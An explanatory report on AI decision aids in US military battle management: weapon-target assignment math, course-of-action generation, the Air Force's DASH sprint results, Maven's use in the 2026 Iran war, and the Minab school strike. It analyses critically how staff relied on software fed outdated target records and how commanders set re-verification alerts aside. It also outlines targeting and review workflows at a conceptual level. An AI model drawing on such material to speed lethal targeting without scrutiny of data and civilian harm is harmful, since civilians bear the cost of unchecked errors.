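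Matching gets harder when many tasks compete for the same aircraft, because the best aircraft for one task may be the only suitable one for another. The classic formulation is the assignment problem. It gives each task *j* a value *V*(*j*) and each type of aircraft *i* a probability *p*(*i*,*j*) of succeeding at it. The software then chooses whole numbers *x*(*i*,*j*), the number of aircraft of type *i* to send to task *j*, so as to minimize

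Σⱼ V(j) × Πᵢ (1 − p(i,j))^x(i,j)

without using more aircraft of any type than are available. The part after the Π sign is the chance that every aircraft sent to task *j* fails. Multiplying it by the task's value gives the value that the air force can expect to miss there, and the Σ sign adds up the tasks.

The formula applies to searching as well as striking. Clayton noted that pairing a sensor with a target is "essentially the same decision" as pairing a weapon with one. Suppose three identical aircraft are available to search two areas. Area A is worth 10, and each aircraft has a 0.6 chance of detecting what is there. Area B is worth 6, and each aircraft has a 0.5 chance. All three aircraft can be divided between the areas in four ways.

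| Aircraft on A | Aircraft on B | Value undetected in A | Value undetected in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 6.00 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.60 | 3.00 | **4.60** |
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.75 | 10.75 |

Sending two aircraft to A and one to B is best because each extra aircraft over the same area adds less than the one before. The first aircraft over A reduces the expected undetected value by 6, the second by 2.4 and a third by 0.96, while the first over B reduces it by 3.

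If the aircraft are identical, the software can assign them one at a time, each to the area where it helps most. This shortcut can fail when the aircraft differ. Checking every possible assignment soon becomes infeasible, since there are about 10^80 ways to assign 50 different aircraft to 40 tasks. Practical solvers rule out large groups of bad assignments without examining each one, or return a good answer that may not be the best.

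Suppose that B's value of 6 comes from yesterday's report of a missile launcher that has since driven away. B's true value is 0, but the solver still assigns an aircraft there because its database contains a 6. That leaves two aircraft to search A, where 1.6 goes undetected instead of the 0.64 that three aircraft would have left. The solver still reports the expected total as 4.6 and the assignment as optimal, although both results would be correct only if the launcher were still at B.

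The third aircraft would do more good over A only if the recorded value of B fell below 1.92. Halving that value from 6 to 3 would therefore not change the plan, but correcting it to 0 would move the aircraft to A. An aid that displayed this threshold would show the planner which fact is worth checking.

The formula also assumes that the aircraft succeed or fail independently. If clouds cover A and both aircraft there carry the same camera, they are likely to miss the same things. In the extreme case, the second aircraft adds nothing, and the plan leaves 7 undetected instead of 4.6. If the sky over B is clear, sending one aircraft to A and two to B would then be better, leaving 5.5 undetected. The solver can account for this only if someone has included the weather in the probabilities.

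### Generating courses of action

After matching an aircraft to a task, a decision aid builds a plan around the match. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) describes this step ("COA" means course of action). The software starts with a matched effect and effector, works out what other effects are needed to support it, and builds a "web of events" that leads to the goal. The web may contain several paths, and it has to account for where every participant ends up afterward.

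In the valley example, the software matches four fighters to the radar. It then works backward to set a place and time for the tanker and the jamming aircraft that support them, and it might add an uncrewed aircraft to confirm the radar's position. The plan isn't finished until every aircraft has enough fuel to get home or start its next task.

Each of these choices multiplies the number of plans. Four options at each of six points give 4,096 plans, and ten such points give over a million. One way to handle this, which the US Army and DARPA supported from the 1990s, is to encode what experienced planners know, for instance that a strike needs a tanker and an escape route, and let the software fill in the details. Another is to search combinations of events and discard any branch that breaks a rule. DARPA's later Deep Green project simulated and compared possible outcomes of a plan that a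 human commander had drawn up. Some recent systems use language models to write the plan.

The software typically fails by omitting an event from a plan or booking the same resource twice. For example, two plans for two radars can each look sound while depending on the same tanker at the same moment. The software can also leave out a good plan. In the 505th Command and Control Wing's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024), Colonel Christopher Cannon explains that the Air Force measures completeness along with speed and correctness because it doesn't want the machine to ignore options that are physically possible and tactically sound. To measure completeness, judges need their own list of good options, which is feasible in an exercise but much harder in a war.

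In 2024, the Air Force described this step as almost entirely human work, with software that only presented information. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third DASH experiment, AI systems took less than a minute to generate courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of aircraft and their routes.

### Ranking them against the commander's guidance

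The software then estimates how each plan would turn out. The Air Force asks for measures of "mission utility" (what the plan would achieve), cost, and upside and downside risk (how much better or worse than expected it could go). These measures can't determine which plan is best until someone decides how much risk a given gain is worth.

When the two enemy fighters threaten the four jets on their way to the radar, the battle manager can keep all four jets on the attack and call in a distant patrol to deal with the fighters. This plan has an 80 percent chance of destroying the radar and a 10 percent chance of losing an aircraft. Alternatively, two of the four jets can break off to meet the fighters, which lowers the chance of destroying the radar to 70 percent and the chance of losing an aircraft to 2 percent.

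A simple score for each option is the chance of success minus *k* times the chance of losing an aircraft, where *k* is the weight given to that loss. If *k* is 1, keeping all four on the attack scores higher, 0.70 to 0.68. If *k* is 2, breaking off two scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. The ranking changes at *k* = 1.25. The commander's guidance probably says something like "accept moderate risk", and whoever translates this into a value for *k* has made much of the decision in advance. If a programmer set the value months ago, neither the commander nor the battle manager may know what it is.

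The estimates also need checking, but running a detailed simulation of every plan takes too long. DARPA's *Improving battle planning through AI* describes a program for reduced-order models, which are simplified, much faster simulations. The goal is to evaluate plans 100,000 times faster than real time, so that a simulated day would take less than a second. DARPA also wants these models to work with others that represent enemy behavior. Modeling that behavior is likely to be harder, because an enemy's decision to switch on a radar can't be calculated from physics the way a missile's range can.

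### Presenting the options

The last step is to show the person a map, a list or a diagram. This step can undo much of the earlier work, because a battle manager with two minutes will not read 4,096 plans. An Air Force solicitation on BidNet Direct, first posted in July 2025, says the software will probably generate more courses of action than people can analyze by hand, and suggests displaying them as a hypergraph. In a hypergraph, one link can connect any number of points instead of just two, so a single link could represent a strike that needs two fighters, a jammer and a tanker at once. This describes the plan accurately, but a tired officer might not find it easier to read than a list.

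A short list of plans can mislead the battle manager. If the top three plans differ only in which tanker they use, the battle manager really has only one option. Scores of 0.70 and 0.68 can make one plan look clearly better even when the underlying probabilities are guesses. A better display would group similar plans, show each plan's assumptions, and mark differences too small to matter.

The Air Force's descriptions differ on how much of the software's work a battle manager would see. The 2025 solicitation for matching software calls for it to expose uncertainties and conflicts. Zall told DefenseScoop that the software services would work "behind the glass, mostly transparent" to the battle manager, meaning largely out of sight, and that their options would counterbalance human biases. They may do that, but a battle manager can't easily correct for a bias in the software without seeing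 which values and records produced the ranking.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System combines several of these parts in one product. Manson compares it to Google Earth for war, with dots on a map that show details such as an object's coordinates, its elevation, what it is and whether it is friendly or hostile. The software helps users sort through data and identify and select targets, and it pairs the targets with weapons. Palantir makes the interface, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other companies supply the AI. According to Manson, the system had more than 25,000 accounts across every American regional command in spring 2026. US forces were using it in the war with Iran.

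Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called Maven "essentially an overlay" in an April 2026 explainer that Newsmax carried. It sits on top of satellite imagery, other sensor data, intelligence on enemy forces and information on troop deployments. The explainer also mentions a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven turning a detected threat into a targeting workflow, weighing available assets and presenting a commander with options. In the Transformational Model's terms, the system covers much of the path from "perceive actionable entity" to "match effectors" and some of what follows.

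A language model lets people use Maven by typing ordinary sentences. An officer can ask which tankers could reach the valley by noon without learning the menus or writing a database query. Many more people can use the system this way, but the underlying records are no better. The model also adds a new source of error, because it might search the wrong region or leave a tanker out of its summary, and the answer would read as smoothly as a correct one.

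As of April 2026, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. The arrangement was ending after a dispute over Anthropic's demand that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. Google, OpenAI and xAI were candidates to replace Anthropic.

### Optimizers and language models

An optimizer and a language model can both produce a plan for the same mission, but they need different inputs and make different mistakes. An optimizer needs someone to turn the problem into numbers and rules. If the rules allow three aircraft and forbid flights over the village, a correctly working optimizer won't return a plan that uses four aircraft or crosses the village. It also can't use information that nobody has encoded. If yesterday's log says the launcher has left area B, but nobody has changed B's value from 6, the optimizer will still use 6.

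A language model could read that note along with the orders, the weather report and a commander's loosely worded guidance, and infer that B isn't worth searching. But it produces a plan by generating likely text, which doesn't guarantee that the plan meets every constraint. A long, persuasive plan might use the same tanker twice or fail to account for the village. Having the model check its own work helps somewhat, but the check can miss the same constraint the plan violated.

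The US Army is developing a planner of this second kind, COA-GPT. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as an experimental platform that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Soldiers took it to a large Army exercise in California in July 2026, but the announcement contains no test results. Amar Marathe, the program manager, considers communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle when many people and systems share the work. To address this, his team lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as type. A line around the village is harder to misread than "avoid the built-up area", but it still doesn't specify whether aircraft may cross it in an emergency.

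The two methods can also work together. A language model reads the guidance and proposes values and constraints, a person confirms them, an optimizer assigns the aircraft, and an ordinary program checks the finished plan for fuel, timing and forbidden areas. This is probably better than using either method alone, because each part does what it is good at and the check doesn't depend on the language model's memory. The main weakness is that the language model can mistranslate the guidance. If it turns "avoid the village until the evacuation is over" into a ban that ends at noon, and the evacuation runs late, the optimizer can still schedule flights over the village after noon, and the plan will pass the final check. The person who confirms the constraints has to catch the error, which is much easier to see in a list of ten rules than in a finished plan with several hundred flights.

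## Tests of AI planning against human planners

Since April 2025, the U.S. Air Force has been testing software for some of these planning steps in two-week events called DASH sprints. They take place in Las Vegas, where a unit called the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis tries out command tools in simulated battles. Coders from several companies and a military team improve their tools during each sprint, and the Air Force then compares the results with those of battle managers who do the same work by hand.

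### DASH-1: deciding what to do about an object

The first sprint, in April 2025, covered "perceive actionable entity". Four companies and the military coders wrote the software, and American and Canadian battle managers used it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley works in public affairs for the 505th Command and Control Wing, so this is an official account.

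Colonel Cannon, who led the program at the time, said average decision time fell sevenfold when people had the software. The software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. The solutions ranged from striking an enemy target to refueling friendly planes, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

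Cannon described the software's errors as "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the software produced about three times as many wrong answers along with three times as many valid ones, and the same number of people had to find the errors.

Everyone did the unassisted run first, so some of the later speed may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference, but the Air Force could have measured its effect by having half the crews start with the software.

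### DASH-2: choosing aircraft and weapons

Six companies and the military team took part in the July 2025 sprint, which covered "match effectors". A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of it for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In 45-minute simulated battles, the software read each new tasking and ranked the available weapon systems, often with an explanation.

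The options included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, said he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance plane, when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting the plane at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A software reminder about the satellite is useful, but a test that includes other services' systems partly measures his lack of training on them.

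Official accounts of the results differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over as the program's director, gave DefenseScoop figures similar to those in the official announcement, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the program, gave reporters different figures, which Breaking Defense published in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

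| Account | Speed of the software | Number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund | 16 times faster than people | 30 times as many | Error rates "commensurate with human error" |
| Henley | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | "On par with human performance" |
| General Claude | About 8 seconds, against about 16 minutes | 10, against 3 | Some plans not fully viable |

General Claude's times differ by a factor of 120. Breaking Defense also counted the extra plans and calculated a 400-fold difference, with the software producing 1.25 plans per second and the staff producing one every 5.3 minutes. Both numbers are far from Ohlund's sixteenfold, and ten plans against three is an increase of about threefold, not thirtyfold. The officers may have been describing different tools or timing different things. One battle manager gave DefenseScoop another baseline, saying the whole process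 took his crew about 10 minutes without AI. The figure that matters to a battle manager is the time from receiving a task to making a decision, including reading the options.

The statements about accuracy are easier to reconcile, because machine plans can be faulty and still no worse than human ones if the humans made as many mistakes. But the statements give very different impressions of the software, and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts General Claude's measured tone with the announcement's enthusiasm. As an example of a faulty plan, he said the software had picked a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather. The software had left out a relevant fact, whereas "hallucination" usually means that a language model has made something up. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in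 checks, and said that a person would have to confirm the plans for the foreseeable future.

About 70 percent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. Ohlund estimated that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person checking all of one tool's solutions in the same time would have about 0.6 seconds for each. If 30 percent were invalid, that would be about 1,800 solutions. A battle manager will only look at the first few, so the validity of the top-ranked options matters much more than that of the whole list. The Air Force has published only the overall figures.

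### DASH-3: building whole plans

In September 2025, British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians for a sprint on generating battle courses of action. Six companies and the military team again supplied the software. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

This sprint produced the program's most striking numbers. The 505th Command and Control Wing reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", against 48 percent of those made by people. People took around 19 minutes and the software less than one. (The wing also gives the speed-up as "up to 90%", which would bring 19 minutes down to only about two.)

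Ohlund added many caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training, with one hour to solve problems that involved several services. Most participants knew air operations best. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

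The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers. They normally use classified networks with real performance figures, but the experiment used unclassified approximations because getting new software approved for those networks might take months. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything.

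The winning company's developers had also prepared the briefing for their software by standardizing the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form the program could use. This is legitimate engineering, and an air force could do the same before a war, but the 97 percent score reflects careful human preparation as well as the software. The score might be lower if intelligence reports arrived in a new format halfway through a battle.

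The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the average. Picking a winner after the fact tends to exaggerate its quality. If six tools each had an 80 percent chance of producing a valid plan, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the highest of the six scores would be about 91 percent on average. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the software's lead over people, but comparing the best tool with the typical human plan still favors the software. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best of each.

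Ohlund's caveats suggest that the test differed too much from the participants' normal work to infer from the 48 percent how often plans made in real command centers are workable. A crew also needs only one valid plan. If it drafts three, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being valid, at least one is valid 86 percent of the time, although the crew still has to recognize which one.

DASH-3 did little to test the weakness General Claude had described two months after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures and delays themselves. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but showing better handling of weather would need a separate test.

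First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was skeptical at first but came to trust the software more. She called some of its output "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use. They also handled only one of the 13 battle management steps in the Transformational Model.

### MASH: three steps in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the steps from the three 2025 sprints in a larger experiment called Multi-DASH, or MASH. Software from different companies carried out the steps in sequence, and an "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs. Space Force members worked alongside Air Force battle managers, and four allied nations observed. *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim, puts the number of personnel at about 100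 but gives no source.

The clearest result is an estimate from Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week to get used to the scenarios. Henley gives no error rates. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was still under way, with early trends similar to those of the previous sprints.

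Error rates matter more when programs depend on each other. Suppose each step is right 97 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the plan. About 91 percent of plans would then succeed over three steps, but only about 67 percent over all 13. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since a later program might notice that an earlier one chose an aircraft without enough fuel. The whole sequence still needs to be tested, even if a single step scores well.

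The Air Force also reported that the volume and quality of the plans rose in the second week. Developers sat behind the operators and changed their programs in response to feedback. These changes make the final runs less convincing as a test, because the programs may have improved mainly at the kind of problem they were being tested on. A new scenario, written by people who had not worked with the developers, would show how much of the improvement carries over to other problems.

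### The sprint of July 2026

The most recent sprint took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Companies and military coders again built tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The results came on September 8 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

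A member of the Space Force led the crew this time. The scenarios included geographic and logistical problems, and the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that laboratory software assessed in real time the runs with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore has measurements to compare, but the announcement gives no figures for speed or validity.

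It contains no workload figures either. The 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with military systems, collected workload data in DASH-2 and contributed analysis to the July 2026 sprint. Elizabeth Frost, who led the sprint for the laboratory, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". That is plausible, but if commanders respond to a faster crew by giving it six taskings an hour instead of one, its members may be just as busy and have less time to check each plan.

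### Who has checked the results

Nobody outside the Air Force appears to have published an independent or peer-reviewed analysis of the DASH data. Journalists have interviewed participants and added useful caveats, but the performance figures come from the Air Force, which runs the program and hopes to buy the software. Colonel Zall, who devised the Transformational Model, told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists", but said the team was trying to apply the scientific method.

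Outside commentary relies on the same official figures. *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, points out that the best DASH-3 tool had specially prepared data and that the whole process was only a two-week sprint. It still treats the result as a reason to consider smaller headquarters and proposes that the Pentagon use one headquarters as a test bed. The essay warns that cutting too many experienced people could make a headquarters less resilient. Those people are also the most likely to notice a subtle fault in a machine's plan.

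### Faulty plans and mediocre ones

The published results don't show how well people catch such faults. In DASH-2, the Air Force compared the speed and quality of work by crews with and without the software. But the accuracy figures it released describe the software's recommendations, not how often people using it approved a bad plan.

Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, 70 of them valid, and a crew approves every valid one. If the crew also approves all 30 faulty plans, 30 percent of the plans it approves are faulty. If it catches 28 of them, the share falls to about 3 percent, the same as for an unchecked tool whose plans are 97 percent valid. A weaker tool with alert users can therefore do as well as a much better one with inattentive users. The better tool might also make its users less attentive, through automation bias.

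Testers could measure how well crews catch faulty plans by mixing plans with known faults into the software's output. The faults would have to be subtle, such as choosing an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, because obvious mistakes would make the crews look more careful than they are. Testers would also need to count the sound plans that crews reject, since a crew that rejected every plan would catch every fault.

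A valid plan can still be a poor one. War on the Rocks describes a valid plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. One plan to destroy the radar in the valley might use four fighters, and another might use every fighter in the theater. Both could succeed, so a pass-or-fail score treats them as equal, even though the second would leave no fighters for the next day's missions.

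Judges could compare the best human plan with the best machine plan without knowing which is which. A better test would run each plan in a simulation against an opponent who reacts to it. Ohlund says that the July 2026 sprint focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and that battle managers will face more problems with "no perfect answer". Those problems are closer to war but harder to score, because the ranking of plans depends on how much risk the commander will accept.

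## Checking machine recommendations in war

In a war, unlike in a DASH sprint, people judge recommendations with real missiles ready to launch, and approving a faulty plan can kill people. Before approving a strike on a target that software has proposed, a reviewer needs to confirm where the information came from, how old it is, what the target is, and how much harm the attack would do to people nearby.

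For the radar in the valley, the reviewer first opens the reports behind the entry and checks that they aren't copies of one another. The reviewer then checks when the observation was made, because a record saved yesterday may contain a photograph from last spring. To confirm the identity, the reviewer compares a recent image with the old one and looks for anything that doesn't belong at a radar site, such as a painted playground. The expected harm depends on the weapon, the time of day and what is nearby. A village school 150 meters away might hold 200 children at ten in the morning and nobody at midnight.

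Misidentifying a target also distorts the estimate of civilian harm. An analyst who mistakes a building for a barracks will count the people inside as soldiers, so the expected civilian harm will be near zero, which then looks like a reason to approve the strike.

### What Maven did in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials have described some of their use of AI on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which commands American forces in the Middle East. He said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, as Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan recounts in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Cooper also said people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

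Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the Maven Smart System at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that it identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Palantir makes the system, so an official speaking at its conference would be unlikely to dwell on its faults.

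The war's best-known figure, 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, has a less official source. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces it to the Washington Post. Brennan also calls it a reported figure, but for the whole campaign she cites a CENTCOM fact sheet that gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's figure.

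Press accounts differ on how many of the first day's targets came from software. Livingstone (2026) says in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 suggestions from the system. No published figure shows how many suggestions the staff rejected, which would be the best evidence of how closely they were checking.

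Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Livingstone describes a larger role, in which Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. AI clearly helped people find and sort targets, but it is not known to have picked the 1,000.

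### How long a review can take

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed those targets. Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty at all times. That gives 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes a day, or 28.8 for each of 1,000 targets. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Reviewers on duty | Targets in 24 hours | Separate reviews of each target | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
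| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 144 |
| 20 | 340 | 1 | 85 |

Half an hour is enough time to open the source reports and compare two images, but probably not to resolve a contradiction between them, particularly if the analyst who could explain it works for another agency and is off duty.

Reviewers may also have more than 24 hours to check targets. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the United States compiles lists of fixed targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinize them. Reviewers then check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spreading the work over 48 hours would double the times in the table, and earlier work on the list would add more, but that earlier work helps only if the site hasn't changed since.

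Reviewers can also divide their time unequally. If they spend 5 minutes on each of 900 routine targets, they have 243 minutes for each of the other 100. This makes sense if they can tell which targets are routine. A building listed for years as part of a naval base looks like one of the easiest cases.

Even careful reviewers let some errors through at this scale. If 1 percent of the records for 13,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, 13 strikes still hit the wrong place.

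### The school in Minab

On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the attack came at about 10:45 local time, while classes were in session. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the installation's perimeter. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that found a wall had appeared between the school and the installation sometime from 2013 to 2016.

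Just Security reports three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second strike hit that room.

Counts of the dead differ, but all the main ones include more than 100 children. The news outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children and 26 of them teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

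The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons experts found that fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use it. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval facility next door on the same day. In March, an unnamed US official said in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault and that there was a new formal investigation. President Trump had at one point blamed Iran without evidence. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

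How the school got on the target list is much less certain, because nearly all the public information about it comes from anonymous sources. They said the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the site a military target and passed that information to CENTCOM. Gizmodo, summarizing the New York Times in March, said investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had been passed along.

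A later Bloomberg investigation, retold in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. It found that some analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. The school had a website and an active social media presence, so a reviewer could have found it without secret intelligence.

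In July, CNN cited three unnamed sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old information and that commanders set them aside, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not reached every fixed site when the war began. A separate surveillance tool had reportedly also detected the changes at the compound, but the finding never entered the main database.

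The reported age of the data is hard to reconcile with commercial images of the site. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on this facility, was more than ten years old. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old image in which the school did not appear. That would date the image to 2019, but commercial images already showed the finished walls in 2017 and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Either the image was older than reported, or it did show signs of a school and nobody recognized them. A warning about the image's date would have helped if it was too old, but if it was misread, a second analyst was needed to check it.

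### People, software or both

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame. They argued that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter this information in the targeting database. They thought AI was unlikely to have made this error because it can take in far more information. Unnamed officials had already told the New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, guessed from the pattern that somebody had fired at old coordinates. Lawfare blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI.

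Officials later told Bloomberg that AI had played a larger part. They said that the military had entered the site into Maven under its old label, and that it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on the software, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since reportedly changed Maven to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

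These accounts are mostly consistent. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and the software processed it as if it were true. Overreliance would explain why nobody caught the mistake, but not how it arose. The officials who spoke to Albergotti are right that an AI system could have compared the images, but only if someone had told it to. At the time, reviewers usually requested such a comparison after noticing an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

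None of this shows that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also distinguishes a machine that decides to attack from one that people use in deciding. It is still unclear whether software or staff moved the site from the long list of possible targets to the short list for the first day. A log of who or what changed the site's priority would probably settle the question.

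Estimating civilian harm was another chance to catch the error. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, though the rules did not require such a review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these specialists across the Pentagon by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

### Questions from Congress

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a person had verified it. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar letter days before. CENTCOM declined to comment on AI's role, and the Pentagon declined to answer the House letter publicly, both citing the pending investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all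 feasible precautions, and a UN investigation later found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official told CNN (in a report carried by KEYT) that the investigation had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed to be examined. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told him that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it needed longer to work out how to prevent them.

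By mid-October the report was still secret. Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was officially ongoing, though for months officials had called it nearly complete. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth another letter on 8 October. The House committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline may achieve little if the Pentagon decides when the report is complete.

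### Civilian deaths in Somalia and aircraft over Iran

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi (2026) looks for a pattern in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars. Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm rose after the US military began using AI in targeting, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The Intercept also published the study, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

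A rise in harm after the software's arrival doesn't prove that the software caused it. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. At about the same time, in March 2017, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. If strikes double while the harm per strike falls by 20 percent, total harm still rises by 60 percent. Harm per strike is also an imperfect measure of the software's effect, because commanders may approve strikes on riskier targets under looser rules.

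The study does weaken the claim that Maven has made strikes more precise. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to show a benefit somewhere, and the Pentagon has the records to look for one. It could compare similar strikes with and without Maven, carried out in the same months under the same rules.

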